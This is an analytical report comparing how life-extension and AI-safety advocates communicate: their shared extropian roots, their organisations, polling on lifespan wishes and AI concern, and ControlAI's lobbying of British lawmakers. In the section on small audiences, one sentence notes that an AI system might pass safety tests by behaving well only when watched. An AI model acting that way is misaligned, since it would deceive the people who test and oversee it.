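# Public communication for life extension and AI safety: strategies and results compared

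## The two causes and the people who promote them

Life extension aims to lengthen human life well beyond today's span by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Both causes started in small circles with almost no public following. They now have paid advocates, rich donors and some allies in legislatures, but they still depend on persuading people to take seriously something that has never happened.

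Of the two causes, only AI safety deals with an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a risk that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His examples include badly programmed superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) but not ageing. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and he classes an individual's death as "personal" and "terminal". Ageing kills most people who escape other causes of death, but humanity survives because children replace the dead. Under a looser definition, never escaping ageing could count as a loss of much of humanity's potential, but the loss would have to be permanent, and nobody can show that while scientists are still working on the problem.

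Life extension and AI safety are worth comparing because their advocates have a similar job. Both groups talk about enormous, unfamiliar outcomes that seemed far off for most of the two causes' history. That is changing for AI, and the campaign group ControlAI warns on its website *Superintelligent AI* that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. The two causes also shared a surprising number of their early advocates.

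### What each cause asks for

Stambler and Milova (2019), in *Longevity Activism*, describe the life-extension movement as a hybrid of advocacy for the aged, for patients and for science. Its advocates want more public and private money for research on ageing, and different rules for testing and selling treatments. They also want doctors and regulators to accept ageing itself as a medical target. This matters because regulators approve drugs against named diseases, so a company with a drug against ageing has no obvious condition to test it on. Advocates distinguish lifespan, the total years a person lives, from healthspan, the years spent in good health, and they have long disagreed about which to promise.

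Advocates of AI safety at first sought researchers, and donors to pay them. They still do, but their public demands have grown to include regulating the strongest systems, slowing development, or banning superintelligence outright. The most sweeping demand comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Many people who work on AI safety would not go that far, and some of them work at companies the ban would close.

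Life-extension advocates mostly want science to go faster with fewer obstacles, while the AI-safety campaigners best known to the public want one branch of it to stop. The two sides also appeal to opposing principles. Max More, a founder of the movement from which both causes drew their early advocates, recalled in a comment on a Roots of Progress newsletter article that he had devised a "Proactionary Principle" against the precautionary principle, which he called disastrous. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, tells its members in its *Communication Strategy* to invoke the precautionary principle.

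### A common origin

The overlap is easy to document because much of it happened in writing. In 1988 More and a friend, Tom Morrow, published fifty copies of the magazine *Extropy*. According to *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and the uploading of minds to computers. An email list followed in 1991. Its members, the extropians, were technological optimists with libertarian leanings, and they formed one branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. More names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. More later spent a decade running a leading organisation for cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

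Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes how he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement academically respectable and free it of what critics saw as "cultishness". Narrower groups then formed around single issues, including life extension and AI. The paper also describes an early appeal to the wider public, Robert Ettinger's 1962 book *The Prospect of Immortality*, which launched the idea of cryonics, though hardly anyone signed up. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and the practice acquired a reputation as a macabre scam.

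Yudkowsky's early messages show him moving towards AI safety without giving up life extension. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the extropians list that he had grown up wanting to explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Then a book by the novelist Vernor Vinge gave him a new purpose, the Singularity, a point beyond which smarter-than-human minds would make the future unpredictable. He was not yet a safety advocate. He accepted that the new minds might take humans apart for spare atoms, but still thought the project worth pursuing.

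Six years later his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky (2004) shared the news with three transhumanist mailing lists in a furious essay against death, in which he estimated that 150,000 people die each day. He gave $1,800 in his brother's memory to the AI institute where he worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that anyone who objected to the institute should consider the Methuselah Foundation of Aubrey de Grey, a biological theorist who hoped to defeat ageing through biomedical engineering. He, and presumably his readers, saw the AI institute and the anti-ageing foundation as alternative "anti-death" charities. In one reply, Michael Dickey suggested that the group had such trouble spreading its ideas because people who accept that technology could extend life indefinitely must also face how final and horrible death is, and most would rather not.

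Bostrom wrote for both causes too. Three years after his paper on existential risks, he surveyed the politics of anti-ageing science in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life Extension* (2005), for a journal of the Oxford Institute of Ageing. He also published *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In the story, a dragon that eats thousands of people a day represents ageing. A video version later reached a far larger audience.

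Early on, this circle had a crude theory of how to talk to outsiders. Yudkowsky drew up a scale of "future shock levels", which ranked technologies by how startling they were. In another message to the list, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale should measure what a person could accept calmly, and complained that nearly everyone used it to measure what fascinated them. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* recommended the scale as a tool for spreading ideas and added that careful wording could move people up it.

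All this is good evidence about the founders but much weaker evidence about their followers. Most people who sign a petition on AI today have probably never heard of the extropians. The founders' views also diverged. When More, Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the list met online to debate AI, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) introduced Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who had radically changed his mind.

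### The organisations

De Grey helped found two of the main life-extension organisations. The SENS Research Foundation, which split off from the Methuselah Foundation in 2009, funded laboratory work on his plan to repair the damage that builds up in cells and tissues with age. It dismissed him in 2021, and he then set up the LEV Foundation, which tests combinations of treatments in mice. LEV stands for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. De Grey coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

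Lifespan.io, formerly the Life Extension Advocacy Foundation (LEAF), specialises in outreach. In 2024 it merged with the SENS Research Foundation to form the Lifespan Research Institute. The institute's page *Longevity Advocacy* gives its first task as persuading the public that the field's work is "desirable, ethical, and feasible". Its ally, the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI), does the lobbying. A4LI has been building a longevity caucus in the US Congress and helped to pass a Montana law that lets clinics sell experimental treatments after only preliminary safety tests. Vitalism is a newer and more radical movement, launched in 2023 by the entrepreneurs Nathan Cheng and Adam Gries on the principle that death is humanity's core problem. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Vitalists* (2026), they wanted a fresh name partly because sellers of unproven supplements had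 adopted the word "longevity".

The oldest of the AI safety groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* dates its founding to 2001, although Yudkowsky was already signing messages as its research fellow in October 2000. For most of its history MIRI did mathematical research on how an AI could keep stable, friendly goals, but it now mainly argues in public for a halt to advanced AI development. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and campaigns. In March 2023 it published an open letter whose signatories asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The Center for AI Safety supports research and is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which leading scientists and company heads put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

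ControlAI and PauseAI are mainly campaigning organisations. ControlAI briefs lawmakers, works with journalists and video makers, and wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. PauseAI runs local volunteer groups, holds protests, and wants an international pause on the most powerful AI systems.

### Frame, channel, salience and mobilisation

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Life-extension advocates debated their frame in *Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog exchange that also covered superintelligent AI. One side argued that naming the end of ageing as a goal was counterproductive because it provokes people who oppose long lives and reminds others of quack products. The other side replied that this was an empirical question, and that the record of cancer and HIV activists, who had reshaped research priorities, suggested that open talk of long-term life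 extension might work best. PauseAI uses two frames. Members cite expert warnings of catastrophe, and they point to present harms such as deepfakes and job losses, which they are meant to describe as the start of something worse.

The channel is the route by which a message travels. Mass outreach is communication aimed at the general public, such as de Grey's 2005 TED talk. The talk has more than 4.8 million views online, and *Meet the Vitalists* quotes Cheng calling it the original video for converting people to longevity. Niche advocacy is aimed at a small chosen audience such as researchers, donors or lawmakers. ControlAI, for example, has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

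Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. In Bostrom's fable, almost everyone in the kingdom fears the dragon. Yet when engineers petition the king for money to build a weapon against it, he is away fighting a tiger that has killed one farmer, and the petition gets lost. A second petition loses out to rattlesnakes. The dragon becomes everybody's first priority only after the campaigners turn to public lectures and rallies, and then the money comes. PauseAI describes its own public similarly, asserting in its guide that most people already worry about AI, support a pause and need only "a little push".

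Mobilisation means getting people who already agree with a cause to act on it, such as by signing, donating, marching, writing to a lawmaker or voting. The Lifespan Research Institute runs a crowdfunding platform through which supporters pay for ageing research directly. ControlAI helps people write to their representatives. By the group's own account, the thousands of resulting messages helped win the support of more than 125 UK lawmakers.

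Each of these efforts relies on a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity is supposed to produce the desired outcome. The two causes have rather similar theories. The Lifespan Research Institute expects favourable public opinion to move policymakers and investors, who then pay for research. ControlAI expects informed citizens to write to lawmakers, who then act to prohibit superintelligence. Any of these steps can fail, so reaching a large audience does little to show that a campaign has changed laws or advanced research.

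### A personal benefit and a shared loss

The two causes differ most in what they offer the listener. Advocates of life extension say that the listener might personally live longer, while advocates of AI safety warn of a loss that everyone would share.

A rich person can fund a longevity company and hope to be among its first patients. Jeff Bezos, Yuri Milner and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have all put money into anti-ageing research. "We don't work in mice. We work in billionaires," the head of one start-up told The New Yorker. Nobody can buy protection from extinction for themselves alone. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets tend to undersupply because people benefit whether or not they paid for it. Life-extension messages can win customers who do nothing to advance the cause, but AI-safety campaigners have nothing comparable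 to sell and need people to act together.

The difference also sets the causes against each other, because superintelligence might itself cure ageing. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works through the trade-off for people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and suppose a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

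(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the same sum would put the limit near 33%. These are break-even points for a choice between launching now and never. Once Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research advances, a delay often comes out best, typically of a few years at most.

The answer depends almost entirely on who is counted. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. If future generations are also counted, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In the online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but thought it worth finding out what it implies. The fable contains the same dilemma. A week before the planned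 launch of the weapon, the king learns that firing at once would save 700,000 lives but that a miss would mean a delay of about four years, and he orders another round of checks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection in *Full Speed Ahead* is partly personal. He is 58, and he writes of his chances of reaching 65 before an AI catastrophe kills him. Such a catastrophe would also harm people now alive, so AI-safety advocates can make a personal appeal too.

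## What the public thinks before any campaign reaches it

Pollsters mostly ask people whether they want life extension, but when the subject is AI, they mostly ask whether people are worried. People can easily show agreement (taking the cause's side), concern (being worried about the problem) or salience (giving the issue priority over others) without the other two. For example, someone can agree that AI companies should slow down and worry about what happens if they don't, but still choose a candidate based on petrol prices.

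### How long people want to live

The usual starting point on life extension is Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), which reports a telephone survey of 2,012 US adults conducted between 21 March and 8 April 2013. Interviewers asked about treatments that could slow ageing and let ordinary people reach at least 120, deliberately without specifying how the treatments would work. Of those surveyed, 38% said they would want the treatments for themselves and 56% said they would not, yet 68% thought most other people would want them. For society as a whole, 41% thought the treatments would be a good thing and 51% a bad thing.

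Of these people, 54% had heard nothing about the idea and only 7% had heard a lot, so this is about as close as polling gets to measuring opinion before any campaign. Those who had heard at least a little split almost evenly on whether the treatments would be good for society (46% to 47%), while those who had heard nothing were clearly against (38% to 56%). Exposure may increase support, but the gap could also exist because people who already like the idea are more likely to have read about it.

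The interviewers asked people how long they would like to live before mentioning any such treatments. The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than US life expectancy at the time, and just 9% gave an age above 100. *To Live or Die* cites a study of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, in which about a quarter wanted to reach 100. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people, whose average answer was 77.1 years, less than they could already expect. Most people would like about as much life as they expect to get, or somewhat more, and very few say 120 years without prompting.

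### The frailty assumption

Many people seem to assume that a longer life means a longer period of frailty. The Japanese respondents who wanted shorter lives tended to be anxious about illness, lost autonomy, money and isolation. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* reports a suggestion that doubters in Pew's survey expected the extra years to resemble the old age they saw around them. A treatment that slows ageing ought to delay illness too, but Pew's interviewers never promised that it would, so respondents could assume otherwise.

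For *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016), Donner, Fortney and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely if promised that they would stay youthful in mind and body, in mind only, or in body only. If promised only one of these, 65.3% chose 85. If promised both, about 80% chose 120 or longer, and 42% of the whole sample wanted to live indefinitely.

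The 45-point difference overstates the effect of promising health, because the question told the people who chose 85 to imagine a youthful mind in an ageing body, or the reverse, instead of letting them make their own assumptions about old age. A second survey of 1,500 people, which Donner and colleagues ran through Google Surveys, is a fairer test. It found that 57.4% wanted to reach 120 without a guarantee of health and 74.4% wanted to with one. That 17-point difference is large for one condition in a survey question, but far smaller than the "order of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

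Another reason for caution is that the paper argues for more spending on ageing research and lists the Health Extension Foundation among its authors' affiliations. The sample may also have been unusually receptive, because interest in science was the main predictor of switching from 85 to a longer life, and only 31 of the 653 people who could have switched lacked that interest.

Donner and colleagues cite research on supercentenarians, people who live past 110, as evidence against the assumption that a long life means a long illness. These people had age-related diseases for only about the last 5% of their lives, compared with about 18% for a control group. But supercentenarians are extremely rare, and their health does not show that a drug could do the same for everyone else.

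The newest survey makes the frailty assumption look less important, at least outside the West. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed home interviews with 2,003 adults in Singapore, conducted in the summer of 2024. Interviewers asked how long people would want to live if they could keep optimal physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose an age between 60 and 90, and only about 8% wanted to live past 120.

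The contrast with the American figures comes partly from the answer options. Donner's respondents had no option between 85 and 120, so anyone who wanted to live to 95 had to round up or down, whereas the Singapore survey had a bracket from 90 to 120. But at most about 35% of the Singapore sample chose anything above 90, so the options can't explain the whole difference. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture matters, and cite earlier work in which people in Hong Kong and Taiwan wanted shorter lives than Americans and Germans did.

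In the same survey, about a third of respondents were willing to take existing medicines, such as the diabetes drug metformin, to "optimise" their health. Willingness depended mainly on whether they thought the medicines would improve their health, and hardly at all on how long they wanted to live. Respondents had just read a text saying that serious side effects were rare, so a third is probably an overestimate. Still, people may accept drugs against ageing even if they don't want to live to 120.

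### The standard objections

Pew developed its list of objections partly from what people volunteered. In 2011 its researchers ran two pilot studies, with more than 500 telephone interviews in total, and asked people to say in their own words what came to mind when they thought about living decades longer. The answers led to questions about overpopulation and inequality, among other things. In the main survey, interviewers read out statements and asked whether people agreed:

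| Statement about life-extending treatments | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants them should be able to get them | 79% | 19% |
| Only wealthy people would have access | 66% | 33% |
| Longer lives would strain natural resources | 66% | 31% |
| Scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects | 66% | 32% |
| The treatments would be fundamentally unnatural | 58% | 37% |
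| The economy would be more productive | 44% | 53% |

These figures probably exaggerate how often people would raise the objections themselves, since it is easier to agree with a statement than to think of it. The objections also don't mean that people want the treatments banned. Although 51% called the treatments bad for society, 79% wanted them open to everyone, so at least 30% of the sample must have held both views.

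Of the objections to life extension, the economic one was most closely tied to people's overall view of it. Seven in ten of those who thought life extension would be good for society expected a more productive economy, compared with a quarter of those who thought it would be bad. Belief in God and attendance at religious services had little or no connection with people's views of its effect on society. Only 10% thought that having more elderly people in the population was bad for society.

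Pew's six statements don't include boredom, another common objection to very long lives. Rosenthal and colleagues don't list it either among the concerns they highlight from a representative survey of 605 Australians, which were living longer in poor health, overpopulation, and research money being diverted from more pressing problems. Slightly under half of the men and about a quarter of the women in that survey said they would take a life-extension pill.

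### What people think of AI

AI-safety campaigners start with a much friendlier public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

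In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Most respondents (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

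However, the public may not see the danger as campaigners do. When Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People in the first group might support a ban on superintelligence, but they might equally be content with tougher laws against misuse.

General attitudes toward AI are also negative. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) both report that more Americans expect or see harm than benefit. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, covered by The Washington Times (2026), found the same.

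| Survey (all 2026) | What it asked Americans about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| NBC News, February–March, in The Washington Times | Their view of AI | 46% | 26% |
| Ipsos | AI's impact on society today | 35% | 10% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in their daily lives | 53% | 34% |

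In a fifth survey, by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor noted that attitudes on this measure had improved for two years before worsening. The percentages vary a lot with the wording and with whether people can choose a middle answer, but the public leans negative in every survey.

The rise in public concern about AI is hard to credit to campaigners. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The open letter on pausing AI and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came out in 2023, but that was also ChatGPT's first full year, and ChatGPT probably did more to raise concern. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, despite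 three more years of campaigning.

Concern that AI might end humanity has risen among US liberals but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

Nearly all of these polls are American. GovAI's review of opinion surveys, *What does the public think about AI?*, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

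### Worried, but about other things more

In the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter complained that YouGov's question about concern over extinction is ambiguous. Some people who say they are "concerned" will mean how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is. Others may only mean that extinction would be very bad, which is hard to dispute. Quinnipiac's 73% could include many people of both sorts.

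The figure is much lower when people are asked about likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters by the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of voters) ranked other issues above AI. That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Most of the 6% who gave AI priority therefore presumably did so for some other reason, such as jobs.

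Jain argues that people who expect humanity to die out care more about something else because the danger stays theoretical until they see the effects in their own lives. Pew Research Center's February survey fits this explanation, since 40% expected AI to be bad for society but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Another explanation, which the polls cannot distinguish from Jain's, is that many people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely do not believe it in the way they believe that their rent will go up.

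Few people name AI when asked for likely causes of extinction without seeing a list. In a 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about 9% of people in the UK did so. Many people also see older threats as likely causes. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US citizens picked up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change.

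AI did not lead voters' concerns in either Gallup's polling or the AP Voter Poll around the November 2026 midterm elections. These polls are a harder test of salience, because voters were about to act on their priorities or had just done so. Shortly before the elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' concerns in Gallup's polling (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

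GZERO Media (2026) reported a much higher figure from a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. The samples differ, since Public First's included countries such as Brazil, India and Nigeria. The question is also easier to say yes to, because a person can expect AI to be a serious worry by 2031 and still vote on something else in 2026.

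A year earlier, Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, had predicted that concern about AI was about to enter the mainstream. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) drew on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Accounts of one of the survey's results conflict. According to a forum post, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%, while Seismic's authors describe it as steady at about 60%. They are closer to the data, but neither version shows how salient the issue is, because both measure how many people worry about it and not which issue they would put first. Among American voters, at least, the 6% in The Argument's poll suggests that concern about AI had not entered the mainstream by the following summer.

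Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by Seismic's researchers, argues that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public gives an issue low priority, and that this currently favours the technology industry in the United States.

### What each cause lacks

The public gives AI safety low priority. PauseAI is right that most people already worry about AI, and roughly right that they support a pause, if slowing down counts as one, though fewer than a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop. But its claim that people need only a "little push" looks too optimistic, because many voters expect extinction but still rank AI below their other issues.

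Life extension lacks public support, at least when people are asked about living to 120. Many Americans are won over if they are promised good health, but advocates cannot yet honestly promise it. In Singapore, most people were content with living to 90 even when asked to imagine that good health was guaranteed. There is far less evidence on how salient life extension is to the public. The closest measure is a 13-year-old Pew finding that more than half of Americans had never heard of the idea.

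Events might change both positions faster than any campaign. In the discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Jain compared the situation to abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Life extension is unlikely to get a crisis, because ageing kills at a steady rate that people are used to. If the Singapore results are any guide, a drug that visibly works would shift opinion.

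## Choosing between specialists, lawmakers and the general public

Whether campaigners for more ageing research funding or a ban on superintelligence try to convince specialists, lawmakers or the general public depends on how they expect the change to happen. Adam Gries of Vitalism told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that "a communication strategy comes from a theory of change," as reported in the Lifespan Research Institute's *Longevity Policy, Advocacy in the Spotlight at Vitalist Bay*.

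Gries described several theories that life-extension advocates hold about how their field will make progress. Some think public opinion has to shift first. Some want to free research from regulation, for instance by moving it to friendlier jurisdictions. Others expect a single result, such as doubling a mouse's lifespan, to greatly increase interest, and a few are waiting for AI to solve ageing. Advocates who expect a mouse result to be enough only need to convince some scientists and their funders, while those who think only governments have enough money need to convince lawmakers, and probably voters too. Gries added that when advocates accuse each other of communicating badly, they sometimes actually disagree about which theory is right.

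### How each route is supposed to work

Appealing to specialists and donors involves the fewest people. An advocate persuades a donor to pay for research, or a scientist to change fields. The research then produces something useful, and a company or government adopts it. This last step is easier for life extension than for AI safety. People would immediately buy a drug that clearly slowed ageing, but companies might not adopt a method that makes an AI system safer but slower or more expensive unless a law requires it.

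Advocates meet lawmakers to explain the problem and ask for a public commitment. The lawmakers then talk to colleagues, question ministers and propose amendments until the government legislates. ControlAI wants to repeat this in many countries. Its founder expects informed governments to form a coalition that could enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions, as countries already do against the spread of nuclear weapons (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*).

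Working through the public takes the most steps. People have to hear about the problem, believe it, and care enough to write to a representative or change their vote, and politicians have to notice. Among American voters, the process currently fails at the third step, since most of those who expect AI to cause human extinction still rank other issues above it.

### The case for a small audience

A small audience can follow a long argument, which matters because the case for worrying about AI has some unintuitive steps. For example, a system might pass its safety tests because it has learned to behave well when watched. Slogans leave these steps out, and a listener who takes in only that AI will be immensely powerful might reasonably conclude that their own country should build it first.

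This can happen even to people who know the argument well. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign for lawmakers to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development. She defined success as both serious investment in British AI and recognition of the threat, with guardrails against it. These aims are compatible, since ControlAI's campaign statement praises specialised AI for science and medicine. But a minister who hears both could easily fund British AI and forget about the threat and the guardrails.

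Small audiences can also respond during a briefing, so advocates can correct mistakes, including their own. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, describes a British parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do about the threat. García Martínez has since brought up practical next steps earlier in the conversation. People who make videos or advertisements usually discover such gaps only after release.

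A few governments and companies will decide how the most powerful AI systems get built, and the officials and lawmakers involved number in the thousands at most. Many of them know little about the subject. García Martínez points out that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff and no time to search for technical papers, so publishing more research won't reach them and someone has to meet them in person.

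While working at OpenAI, Richard Ngo wrote that he was concerned about how public advocacy would affect the advocates themselves. He hoped that the AI safety community would know more than anyone else about the newest models, and that competent people would be ready to run the new institutions when the public eventually demanded regulation. He feared that a movement centred on activism might instead come to oppose the most productive research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power because it might make people feel better without solving the "real problem".

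Ngo admitted that he was appealing to intuition, and he wasn't asking anyone to stop campaigning for a pause. One person replied with the reverse of his scenarios, in which the researchers make too little progress and draw talent into building stronger AI, while the activists succeed as environmentalists did when they moved hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Another replied that the choice between the two groups was false, because researchers can accept the activists' true beliefs and reject the false ones. Ngo's worry seems a better reason for keeping research and campaigning somewhat separate than for avoiding the public.

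### The case for going to the public

Advocates who rely on private meetings have to compete with professional lobbyists. García Martínez cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. A small campaign will never win by holding more meetings than the industry, but ministers want to be re-elected, so voters may still influence them, even in a department that has met Google 37 times.

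The best support for this argument is Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate takeovers, a subject that few voters followed. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and informal committees did much of the rule-making. These advantages mattered much less when the public started paying attention, as it did to executive pay.

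In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. Once they accounted for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. If that is right, mass outreach will do little to change policy unless it also wins over the affluent or organised interest groups.

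However, average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the data and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class.

Paul Burstein's reviews are more encouraging. In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), he found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, and that it mattered more when the issue was salient. Three years later he warned that such estimates were too high, because researchers mostly study issues people already care about. For campaigners this is a weak objection, because it means that opinion matters most where the public is already engaged, and mass outreach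 tries to create that engagement.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but this research suggests they will have little influence while so few of them vote on the issue. It also suggests that life extension might do better with less public attention. AI-safety campaigners want to restrain a rich industry, so a lack of public attention helps their opponents. Longevity advocates mostly want research money and looser rules, and no comparable industry opposes them. They may be the best-organised group on a subject that few voters follow, and publicity could draw in the half of the public that told Pew such treatments would be bad for society.

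Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign shows that public pressure can help change the law. According to lgonza, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs after the campaign began in May 2005, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. But conditions were good, since the organisation had well over a hundred staff and most people already accepted that climate change was real. Greenpeace was less successful at turning public support into pressure on politicians. Its volunteers collected 223,737 pledges from voters in 2023–24, but candidates received only about 10,000 emails.

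### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI has tested the lawmaker route more thoroughly than any other group in either cause. It started without contacts in Parliament. In the early months, cold emails led to about 60 meetings, and 20 lawmakers, a third of those it met, signed its statement. Staffers and MPs had told the campaigners that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but the statement cites experts' warnings of extinction. It also describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

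By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. With about three full-time staff, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the lawmakers it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards.

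These figures suggest that support also spread without briefings. Even if the 48.5% applied to all 160 meetings, the meetings would account for only about 78 signatures, so more than 40 lawmakers must have signed for some other reason. In García Martínez's plausible account, the first few supporters were the hardest to win, and growth was then steady up to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and lawmakers found it easier to sign once people they trusted had signed. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

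To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others. Three of the eight, like ControlAI, were asking Parliament for a particular law or vote:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (regulation of powerful AI) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 9–15 |
| People's Pledge (a referendum on EU membership) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | About 4–6 |
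| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | About 15, mostly voluntary |
| Big Ask (a climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 120–150 |

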